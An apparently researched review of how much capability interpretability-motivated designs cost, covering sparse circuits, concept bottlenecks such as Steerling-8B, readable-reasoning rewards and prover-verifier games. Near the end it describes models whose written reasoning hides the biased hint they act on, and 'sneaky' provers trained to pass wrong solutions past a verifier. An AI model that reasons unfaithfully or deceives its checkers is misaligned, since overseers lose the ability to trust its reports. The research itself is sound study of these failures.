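OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, names two ways around the inefficiency. One is to train interpretable models more efficiently, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. The researchers tried the second on a small scale by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with bridges that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the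 change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. This approach leaves the dense model's capability intact, but the explanations it gives are only as good as the match between the two models.

### Does sparsity hurt some tokens more than others?

All these comparisons measure capability by average loss, which could hide damage to a single skill. Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found that the same tokens tend to be hard for both. The correlation was strong, about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

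This is evidence that sparsity did not greatly change what the models are good at. If it had made many easy tokens hard and many hard tokens easy, the correlation would have been lower than it is between two dense models.

The correlation is weak evidence against damage to a narrow skill, because most of it arises from some tokens being harder than others for every model. Suppose token losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats and two dense models correlate at 0.95. If one model becomes 1 nat worse on a random 1% of tokens, the correlation falls only to 0.949. A failure the size of Hyena's at recall, 0.84 nats on 6.4% of tokens, would lower it to about 0.94. Either change would be easy to miss on a scatter plot. The models were also small and trained only on Python, so the result does not cover skills such as recalling facts about people.

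A better test would divide the tokens into slices and report the difference in loss on each. OpenAI has released the weights of its sparse models, so anyone with suitable dense models for comparison could run it.

The bracket-counting circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the sparse model would close a long nested list with one bracket when it needed two. The sparse model made this mistake, but so did dense models of similar capability, so this weakness is not due to sparsity. The result also shows how a readable circuit can help researchers find a fault in ordinary models.

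### Accuracy on simple proofs

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares dense and sparse models task by task, although the study has a different purpose. Sheng and Fu trained models with 416 million parameters to write single steps of logical proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. They set 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights to zero and trained three models at each level. Four of the nine tasks needed one rule of logic, and the other five required combining rules.

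After supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, the dense models averaged 93.9% and the 90% sparse models 98.4%. The table shows accuracy on the five combined tasks for one dense and one 75% sparse model at this stage, with 200 questions per task.

| Statement to prove | Dense | 75% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 53.5% | 100% |
| (p or q) and r | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 53.5% | 99.0% |
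| (p and q) and r | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| (p or q) or r | 30.0% | 97.5% |

The sparse model did far better on the three statements whose outermost connective is "or", but this may only mean that the dense model had a bad run. If that dense model got nearly all the one-rule questions right, it averaged about 82% over the nine tasks, and the other two dense models must have scored close to 100% for the three to average 93.9%. The sparse model would then have no advantage over those two.

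The supervised results are mixed too. On the narrowest training data, accuracy rose from 59% for dense models to 74% for 90% sparse ones, but on two more varied datasets it fluctuated with no clear trend. Sheng and Fu used the same learning rate at every level of sparsity, which may have suited some levels better than others.

These results show that moderate sparsity doesn't necessarily damage a simple skill. They are weak evidence about OpenAI's models, because even the 90% sparse models kept 100 times the share of weights that OpenAI's sparsest models kept. The tasks were also narrow enough that a model of this size probably had more capacity than it needed. Models that averaged 96% on the usual format scored below 3% when the researchers changed the format or added more irrelevant premises.

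A similar comparison is still missing at the levels of sparsity that make circuits readable. It could start with the accuracy of whole sparse and dense models on OpenAI's 20 tasks, since the published circuit sizes measure how compactly a model does a task but not how accurately. It should then cover rarely used library functions, arithmetic, and variables defined many lines earlier. Testing general knowledge or recall over thousands of tokens would require new models trained on ordinary text, with longer context windows.

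### Do the circuits describe what the model does?

Removing or separating connections is worth the drawbacks only if the resulting circuits are accurate. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread study by Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic, cites a replication of OpenAI's work that casts doubt on their accuracy. The replication found that a circuit can be small and readable without being faithful, meaning it does not reflect how the whole model reaches its answer.

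In the replication, which used three tasks in simple English, sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". When a test sentence had two people of the same gender, the whole model still usually chose the right pronoun for the first, but many of the pruned circuits almost always chose the wrong one. They had apparently learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender, which worked on all the examples used for pruning.

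These findings concern the pruning method and don't settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. But they make the 16-fold reduction in circuit size a less reliable measure of what developers gain from the extra compute.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by testing one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. A rule counts as good if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions and keep working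 on new text.

By the paper's strictest measure, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule. (The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match this measure.) The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model from the replication, 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture and training text, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another dense model.

The gap between the two models from the replication is good evidence that sparsity makes single weights easier to describe. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the test couldn't detect, because the rules covered only nearby tokens and couldn't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". A successful rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The comparison also doesn't match the models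 on capability, so it can't show how much interpretability improves for a given loss of performance.

### Would a model miss its least useful connections?

Some connections in a dense model do nothing useful. Features share the residual stream, so a useful connection between two of them can create accidental connections between others. Turner and colleagues call these accidental connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful. If a sparse model lacked only interference weights, sparsity would not reduce its performance.

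Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, then rewrote it as 331 million direct connections between input tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens. One of the strongest connections from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", makes the model more likely to predict "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

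The researchers ranked all the connections by how much removing each one would change the model's predictions, then removed them from the bottom up.

| Connections removed | Increase in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing 99% of the connections damaged the model severely. Removing 70% still left about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half the connections in a random sample reduced the loss on average, so a developer could remove only a limited number without losing something useful. Turner and colleagues suspect that many more could be removed if the model were divided into parts in a better way.

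The model may have lost rare skills even though its loss rose only slightly. The ranking averages each connection's effect over 537 million tokens, which favours common skills. A connection that changes predictions by 1 nat on one token in 100,000 ranks no higher than one that changes them by 0.001 nats on one token in 100. Pruning from the bottom would therefore tend to remove connections for rare subjects early, even if they matter a great deal for those subjects. The researchers also found that a single connection typically improves predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others. They did not report the change in loss by type of token, which would show whether predictions of rare words or facts worsened most.

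This experiment removes connections after training, whereas a model trained to be sparse could adapt to having fewer. It also edits an expanded description of the model, in which a removed connection may not correspond to any single weight in the original. The results therefore suggest which connections a dense model can do without, but they don't estimate how much weight-sparse training reduces performance.

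### Splitting the residual stream

A developer can also restrict which parts of the model communicate, instead of removing connections one by one. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to the first stream, which starts with the input tokens, and the feed-forward layers write only to the second. Attention and the feed-forward layers can both still read the sum of the two streams, but a researcher can see what each contributed.

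The design also limits how attention heads share information. In the strictest version, each head works on its own section of the stream. A looser version uses what Kerce and Fox call Kronecker mixing, which lets heads exchange information but controls the flow from one head to another with a single number. With six heads, a 6-by-6 table holds all of these numbers for one point in the network.

They trained models with about 29 million parameters on school lessons in mathematics, science and reading.

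| Restriction on mixing between heads | Loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Separate heads in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Separate heads in attention and feed-forward layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

An increase of 0.06 nats means that the right token typically gets about 6% less probability, and 0.20 nats means 18% less. These figures understate the increase in loss over an ordinary transformer because the model in the first row already has two streams. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. Adding that 0.09 to the 0.06 gives a total increase of about 0.15 nats, but this is a rough estimate because the experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths.

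Part of the increase in loss may come from having fewer parameters. Kronecker mixing replaces 516-by-516 weight matrices with tables of 36 numbers, which removes about 3.2 million weights from a six-layer model. A comparison with an ordinary model of the same reduced size would show how much of the increase this explains. The losses also have no error bars, so the difference between 2.48 and 2.50 may be noise.

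The study reports one observation about a specific skill, matching a pronoun or description to the earlier word it refers to. With separate attention heads, one head attended most strongly to the right word in 48% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. This suggests that the restriction makes heads specialise, but it doesn't show which model handles pronouns better, because the unrestricted one could combine several weaker heads. Kerce and Fox say that their design still needs tests on downstream tasks. Recall would be a good first test because it depends on several heads passing information to one another.

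### Making attention sparse

Attention usually spreads some weight over many earlier tokens, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Sparse attention limits each head to a few. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies this after ordinary training and reports that the model keeps its original loss. Barez and colleagues describe a related system, SPARTAN, which predicts how objects in a scene will behave. Its training penalises the number of attention links while holding the loss at the level of a dense model.

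Sparse attention therefore seems to raise average loss much less than sparse weights do. But training could still remove connections that matter only for predicting an occasional name.

Recall may survive the removal of connections. Zoology restored most of the missing recall even when it applied attention only to tokens that had already occurred in the text. A sparse head would have the information it needs if it kept the link to the right earlier token. Questions that depend on several distant facts are harder, because the head may need more links than its training allows.

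This is easier to test with sparse post-training than with most interpretable designs, because the original model is a nearly ideal baseline. Researchers could ask both versions the birth-year questions with increasing amounts of unrelated text and count how many answers change from right to wrong. They would also need a copy of the original model that had the same extra training without the sparsity penalty, to check that any loss of recall came from the missing links.

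## What does routing predictions through named concepts cost?

A concept bottleneck restricts what passes between two stages of a model, without changing the model's neurons or connections. The first stage turns the input into scores for concepts with human-readable names, and the second makes the prediction from those scores. In the strict form that Gao and colleagues describe in their survey, the second stage receives only these scores. Researchers first built these models for classification, where it is easiest to see what a bottleneck can lose.

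### What the list of concepts leaves out

Suppose an image classifier has to name a bird's species from six yes-or-no concepts, such as "has a red breast" and "has a hooked beak". Six answers allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With ten species, each can have its own combination, so the bottleneck need not reduce accuracy. With 200 equally common species, the second stage can name at most 64 of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 32% however good the first stage is.

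Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, state the general rule in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Here Y is the correct answer, Z is the model's internal representation of the input, C is the set of concept scores and Ŷ is the prediction. The model computes the concept scores from Z, so they can't contain more information about the answer than Z does. The prediction may contain even less, because a second stage simple enough to inspect may not use all the information in the scores. For example, a linear second stage can't capture an effect that depends on the square of a concept's score.

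By this rule, using named concepts should lower accuracy more on a harder dataset if the difficulty comes from fine distinctions that the concept list doesn't cover. If it comes from blurred photographs, an ordinary classifier loses accuracy too, so the gap between the two models need not grow. This prediction comes from theory, not from measurements across image datasets.

Measured accuracy can also mislead in both directions. Concept scores are usually fractions, so training can encode extra information in them. A score of 0.83 for "red breast" might come to indicate one species and 0.81 another. This is called leakage. It restores accuracy, but the concept's name no longer fully describes what its score represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

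Poor concept labels could reduce a bottleneck's accuracy even if its list of concepts were complete. Many image bottlenecks get their labels from pretrained models. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on pictures of the same handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. When asked which of two pictures was redder, the models often gave wrong or conflicting answers, and two of the models could change their answer when the pictures swapped places.

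### What a leftover channel restores

A fixed list of named concepts is much more limiting for predicting text than for classifying birds. Knowing that a passage is about contract law narrows down the next word, but doesn't determine whether it is "the" or "a".

In a small comparison, Barbiero and colleagues trained an ordinary language model and four interpretable ones on simple children's stories, all with the same underlying GPT-2 architecture. The interpretable models used 623 concepts, and the vocabulary had 2,000 tokens. The strict bottleneck model's perplexity was more than ten times the ordinary model's, so its loss was at least 2.3 nats higher.

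The other three models had a leftover channel, a form of side channel. The first left this channel unrestricted. The second copied the design of Steerling-8B, in which training discourages the leftover channel from repeating what the concepts already carry. In the third, Barbiero and colleagues' own design, the leftover channel may reuse concept information but can't influence how the concept part trains. All three closed most of the gap, and the third had the lowest perplexity of the interpretable models.

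The paper's abstract overstates the results by claiming that such models "match" ordinary ones. The unrestricted and Steerling-like models had perplexity within "a small factor" of the ordinary model's, and even a factor of 1.2 would mean a difference of 0.18 nats in loss per token. The comparison also measures only perplexity on one kind of very simple text, so it can't show which skills suffered.

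The leftover channel makes the model less interpretable. When the researchers changed a concept's score, the next-token probabilities moved only about a third as much in the model with the unrestricted channel as in the strict bottleneck. In the researchers' own design, they moved about twice as much as with the unrestricted channel. But switching off that design's leftover channel raised its perplexity to roughly the level of the strict bottleneck, so nearly all the recovered fluency came from the channel, which has no named concepts.

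### How Steerling-8B is built

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is the largest model of this kind. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, not strictly from left to right. Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, and splits the list of numbers h that the transformer produces for each token into three parts:

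h = k + u + ε

- The known part k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. Nearly all are topics, and the rest include about 80 tones of writing.
- The unknown part u is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns for itself and that have no names at the start.
- The leftover ε is whatever the first two parts fail to capture.

Guide Labs made the list of known concepts by having a language model tag 44 million passages, grouping the about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and merging the duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training collection.

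The output layer is linear, so each possible token's score is the sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the leftover. Suppose the token "court" gets 3.5 from known concepts, 1.8 from unknown ones and 0.7 from the leftover. Concepts then account for 5.3 of 6.0, or 88%. Madsen and colleagues report that this share averages 87.6% for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning. Because the share includes unknown concepts, it doesn't show how much of a prediction can be explained in words.

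The three parts always add up to exactly h because ε is defined as the remainder, so in normal use the output layer receives everything it would in an ordinary model. The constraint comes from training, which randomly drops some of ε, rewards the model for detecting the right concepts, and part of the time replaces its concept scores with the correct labels. Steerling-8B is a much milder bottleneck than the strict kind, and any loss of capability must come mainly from how this training affects the rest of the network.

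### How much does removing the leftover cost?

Before the main run, Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer, one with the leftover channel and one without it. Accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% without the channel, compared with 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the channel cut the model's margin over guessing by nearly half. Validation loss was also clearly higher without the channel throughout training. The team kept the channel because of these results, though they came from only one short run of each version.

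Two earlier accounts from the company are more optimistic. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, says that removing the leftover from the finished model has "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a module with no leftover and still report only a small gap from ordinary models.

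Training length may explain part of the conflict. During Steerling-8B's first training stage, the share of predictions that came from concepts rose from 62% to 85%, so a long run leaves less in the leftover than a short one. The design of the unknown concepts may also matter. The later version compresses their vectors to save parameters, and in a small test this reduced the concepts' share from about 90% to 80%. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A team that wanted to drop the leftover would have to train a larger model without it before trusting the optimistic result.

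### The matched scaling study

The best evidence on the module itself comes from Madsen and colleagues' matched comparison on left-to-right and diffusion models. They trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss reachable at each budget. They then fitted a power law across budgets, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent. In a second fit, they also estimated a minimum loss that more compute could not reduce.

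| Model | Exponent | Lowest possible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 nats (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 nats (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 nats (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 nats (0.14 to 2.47) |

The paper concludes that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and that the performance penalty of interpretability therefore doesn't grow with scale. But a fixed change in the exponent means that the difference in loss changes with scale. With exponents of −0.070 and −0.060, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss by about 2.3% more than the ordinary model's. Taken literally, these results imply that the concept model would eventually overtake the ordinary one and end up 0.66 nats better. That is hard to believe, since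 the lowest possible loss is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is, and the text is the same for both models.

Madsen and colleagues suggest a better explanation: the module handicaps the smallest models. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so adding it increases a transformer from 9 million parameters to 83 million, but a larger one from 5.7 billion to only 6.0 billion. By the paper's formula for compute, the module takes about 34% of the operations per token when the transformer has 86 million parameters and about 6% when it has 3.2 billion. As models grow, this handicap shrinks and the gap narrows. The narrowing is weak evidence of how large a gap remains once the handicap is gone.

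The compute budgets listed in the paper also run only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a 50-fold range, although the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the study's largest budget. All the models in the study shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

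The fit to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, so developers can forecast the loss of a concept model fairly well. These figures don't show how much the concepts add to the loss, because there was no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to compare with Steerling-8B.

The concept labels complicate the comparison in two small ways. Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with a model of about 0.6 billion parameters takes roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. This is about 2% of Steerling-8B's training compute, and the budgets don't include it. The labels also give the concept models information that the ordinary models don't get, which could offset part of a real loss in performance.

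The study is reasonable evidence that the module doesn't raise average loss by a large or rapidly growing amount at small scale, but it doesn't establish that the increase is small and fixed at 8 billion parameters.

### Matched results on tasks

Ismail and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the module, for three sizes of each type of model. They report that the curves almost overlap throughout training, especially for larger models. But each curve is an average over five tests of common sense and science questions (HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and WinoGrande), so a 5-point drop on one of them would lower the average by only 1 point. The tests don't cover knowledge as measured by MMLU, multi-step mathematics, code or recall from long texts.

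The later paper tests many settings of the module but never removes it. Its results still show that some interpretability can be gained with little effect on performance. In one pair of runs, the team replaced the model's scores for known concepts with correct labels half the time, and either continued this throughout training or phased it out. Continuing it improved how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promoted, from about 2.6 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, as judged by a language model. Loss, HellaSwag and a continuous version of the MMLU score hardly differed between the two runs.

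One comparison in the paper gives matched scores for each task, but it tests only an addition to the module. Guide Labs added short training phases to teach the model to respond when users amplify a concept as it writes. It trained two copies of the same checkpoint on 10 billion tokens, one with these phases and one without.

| Benchmark | Without steering phases | With steering phases | Difference (points) |
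|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.0% | 38.4% | +1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 49.9% | 50.5% | +0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 68.2% | 68.1% | −0.1 |
| WinoGrande | 61.8% | 61.1% | −0.7 |
| GSM8K | 43.1% | 41.5% | −1.6 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If the two models disagree on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With one run of each model, the table rules out a large loss on these five tests but not a loss of a point or two.

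Steering text with a concept can lower its quality even if having the concept in the model doesn't. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model rated the first-stage model's ordinary text 1.11 for quality and its steered text 0.97. Asking for the same concept in the prompt produced text rated 1.59, although the concept came through less strongly. Further training, including the steering phases, raised the quality of steered text to 1.06.

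### MMLU fell while the loss held steady

Steerling-8B's first training stage took 21 days on 320 GPUs and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. Validation loss fell quickly in the first half and then levelled off. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA stayed near their peaks, but scores on MMLU and WinoGrande peaked around the midpoint and then declined. The MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak.

That understates the damage, because guessing alone gives 25% on MMLU. The model's final score of 29.8% implies a peak of about 40%, so it fell from about 15 points above chance to about 5 and lost roughly two thirds of its measurable ability on the test.

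Madsen and colleagues attribute the decline to the masking schedule rather than the concepts. The average share of masked tokens rose from about 20% at the start of training to 80% at the end, and scores on the two benchmarks began to fall as that share approached half. The model has little context when most of the text is hidden. The team had chosen this schedule partly for its lower validation loss, after it looked very slightly better than uniform masking in an earlier test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

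To check the explanation, they trained the final checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens under each of two schedules.

| Benchmark | Before | Uniform masking | Heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8% | 41.6% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K | 14.0% | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.4% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| HellaSwag | 67.3% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| WinoGrande | 59.6% | 62.8% | 62.8% |

For MMLU, this is strong evidence, because both runs had the concept module and the same data, and only uniform masking restored the score. For WinoGrande, the explanation is weaker, because the score recovered equally well under heavy masking. Something else that changed, such as the data mixture, must have helped.

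The model may have kept most of its knowledge and lost the ability to pick the right letter on MMLU, although the paper describes the drop as lost knowledge. The recovery took ten billion tokens, less than 1% of the first stage, which seems too little to relearn the contents of 57 subjects. MMLU also depends on recall from the prompt, and training on heavily masked text gives little practice at that. Scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter would test this explanation.

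The experiment can't rule out that the concept module contributed to the drop in MMLU. Over the same period, the model came to depend more on its own concept scores, and its known and unknown concepts began to carry overlapping information. Only an ordinary diffusion model trained on the same schedule could show whether MMLU would have fallen as far without the module.

### What the benchmark scores hide

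Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B, after a second training stage of 150 billion tokens, with six open models of similar size. They describe it as within about 10% of the others' average performance. LLaDA 8B is the closest in design because it is also a diffusion model. Llama 2 7B is an older left-to-right model.

| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | LLaDA 8B | Difference from LLaDA | Llama 2 7B | Difference from Llama 2 |
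|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | 45.9 | +6.4 | 46.3 | +6.0 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 73.6 | +2.3 | 79.1 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 70.5 | −0.2 | 76.0 | −5.7 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 74.8 | −10.6 | 72.5 | −8.3 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 65.9 | −19.5 | 45.9 | +0.5 |
| Math | 8.0 | 31.4 | −23.4 | 4.3 | +3.7 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 70.3 | −25.9 | 13.1 | +31.3 |
| **Average** | 51.6 | 61.8 | −10.2 | 48.2 | +3.4 |

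Steerling-8B averages 10 points below LLaDA, but it leads by 6.4 points on one test and trails by 25.9 on another. Compared with LLaDA, it is weaker in knowledge and mathematics but not in common sense. Compared with Llama 2, it scores 31 points higher on GSM8K and lower on all three common-sense tests, so the same concept module can't have caused both patterns.

The other models' extra compute and different training data explain at least part of these patterns. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's first training stage were mathematics or code, and the model scored 14.0% on GSM8K after that stage. Training it on 10 billion more tokens from a mixture that was half mathematics raised the score to 44.1%. A more varied mixture gave a lower GSM8K score, 32.8%, but a higher MMLU score, 41.6% rather than 37.6%. The choice of mixture therefore changed the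 GSM8K score by about 11 points and the MMLU score by 4, with the same concept module.

The test procedures also differ. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' reports. OLMo 2 7B scores 79.8% on ARC-Challenge, while the other five models score between 46% and 53%. The gap is probably due more to a different question format than to a much better model.

Even the lead over LLaDA on ARC-Challenge depends on the version tested. Guide Labs also trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions and compared it with the instruction-following version of LLaDA, letting both models write their answers. Steerling-8B scored 50.5% on ARC-Challenge and LLaDA scored 88.5%, a deficit of 38 points where Steerling-8B had previously led by 6.4. Steerling-8B may be particularly weak at choosing an answer from a list, which would also lower its MMLU score. The cause could be its concepts, its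 masking history or its shorter training.

### What a matched model would add

An ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model would separate these causes if it had the same data, masking schedules and training length but no concept module. The gap between Steerling-8B and LLaDA on any test is then the sum of two parts:

(Steerling − LLaDA) = (Steerling − matched model) + (matched model − LLaDA)

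The first part is the effect of the module, and the second is the effect of everything else, including data and compute. On MMLU the total is −19.5 points. If the matched model scored 48%, the module would account for 1.6 points and the rest for 17.9. If it scored 60%, the module would account for 13.6. We can't tell from the published scores which is closer to the truth.

The first stage of Steerling-8B's training took about 161,000 processor-hours, and training a matched model would take nearly as many. Testing models that Guide Labs has already trained would take much less compute and could be a first step. Three of the four compute budgets in the scaling study are almost the same for models with and without concepts, so the team could compare the two kinds task by task. The largest shared budget was about 1/760 of Steerling-8B's, so the team would have to measure bits per byte instead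 of accuracy to avoid floor effects.

Such a test could also check whether the concept list determines which knowledge the model loses. Science accounts for 38% of the known concepts and medicine for 8%, while many other fields account for far less. If the module damages knowledge that has no named concept, the gap between the paired models should be widest on questions about subjects the list barely covers.

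## What does keeping a model's written reasoning readable cost?

The designs covered so far restrict a model's internal computation. Rewards for readable reasoning apply only to the chain of thought, the steps a model writes before it answers. Developers improve these steps with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends partly on how easy the steps are to read, the model learns to write more readable steps.

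The effect of rewarding readable reasoning is easier to isolate than the effects of the other families of interpretability-motivated design. Two copies of one checkpoint can go through the same training, one with the readability reward and one without, which provides a closely matched baseline. If the reward makes the model worse, its answers should be less accurate or use more tokens.

A model's written reasoning can be readable without being faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a well-known test in which researchers put a biased hint in the prompt. Models act on the hint even when their written steps never mention it. Rewarding readability doesn't correct this, because a person can easily follow an argument that doesn't describe the model's computation.

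Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some ask people or an AI judge whether they can follow the steps. But a chain of reasoning can be coherent line by line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and a fixed format. It became good at mathematics and programming, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines as

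words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The developers added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the target language is English. A correct answer with reasoning that is 70% English earns 1.7, and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1. A wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one, so the reward shouldn't teach the model to give up correct answers to keep its reasoning in English.

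A reward for consistent language has more influence on easy problems. DeepSeek's algorithm compares 16 attempts at each problem by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only because of language, and the division enlarges even small differences to the same scale as large ones. The model could therefore learn on easy problems to avoid mixing languages, even if mixing them would have helped on hard ones.

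To measure the effect of the language consistency reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but kept declining without it as training went on. The two versions performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark, and the version with the reward did slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer the more readable output, which is some evidence that a lab will accept slightly worse performance in exchange for readability.

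The comparison is well matched, but it covers one small model and one benchmark for each skill. DeepSeek shows the scores as training curves and describes the coding loss only as "slight", so the loss could be noise. If the loss is real, it may be partly because reasoning about a program contains many variable names and keywords, which could lower the fraction, depending on how DeepSeek counts them.

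The scores of the full-sized model at different stages show a different pattern.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
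| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The final R1 is worse than R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and on science, and much better at programming. These differences don't isolate the effect of readability, because R1 started again from the same base model and the stages differ in their data and length of training. The low scores in the second column were measured before the language reward was added, when R1 had trained on only a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The science difference is small for a test of 198 questions. If only one of the two models is right on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

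Keeping reasoning readable may reduce accuracy more in languages that a model knows less well. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed its language-consistency reward, accuracy rose, but the model responded to every question in English. A user who doesn't read English would then be unable to read the explanation. The model probably learned to reason better in English because it had seen more English text. If so, more training in the other languages could reduce the loss of accuracy.

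### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An argument written in a single language can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded checkability directly. They trained a language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge. In the main experiment, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. The problems were school mathematics from GSM8K, plus 100,000 similar synthetic problems.

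Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

The sneaky solutions gave the next verifier harder examples to learn from. To measure whether people benefited too, the researchers asked contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds.

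A prover rewarded only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors took longer to judge them and made more mistakes. The helpful prover's accuracy also rose substantially, and its solutions ended up as easy to judge as those from before training. But it remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other's at 80%. It therefore made about twice as many mistakes, on problems that are easy by current standards.

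Part of this loss may come from the particular reward, which depends on how the verifier's score for each solution compares with the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem. The table shows four invented attempts by a helpful prover.

| Solution | Verifier's score minus average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct | −0.2 | −1 |
| Incorrect | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Incorrect | −0.9 | −1 |

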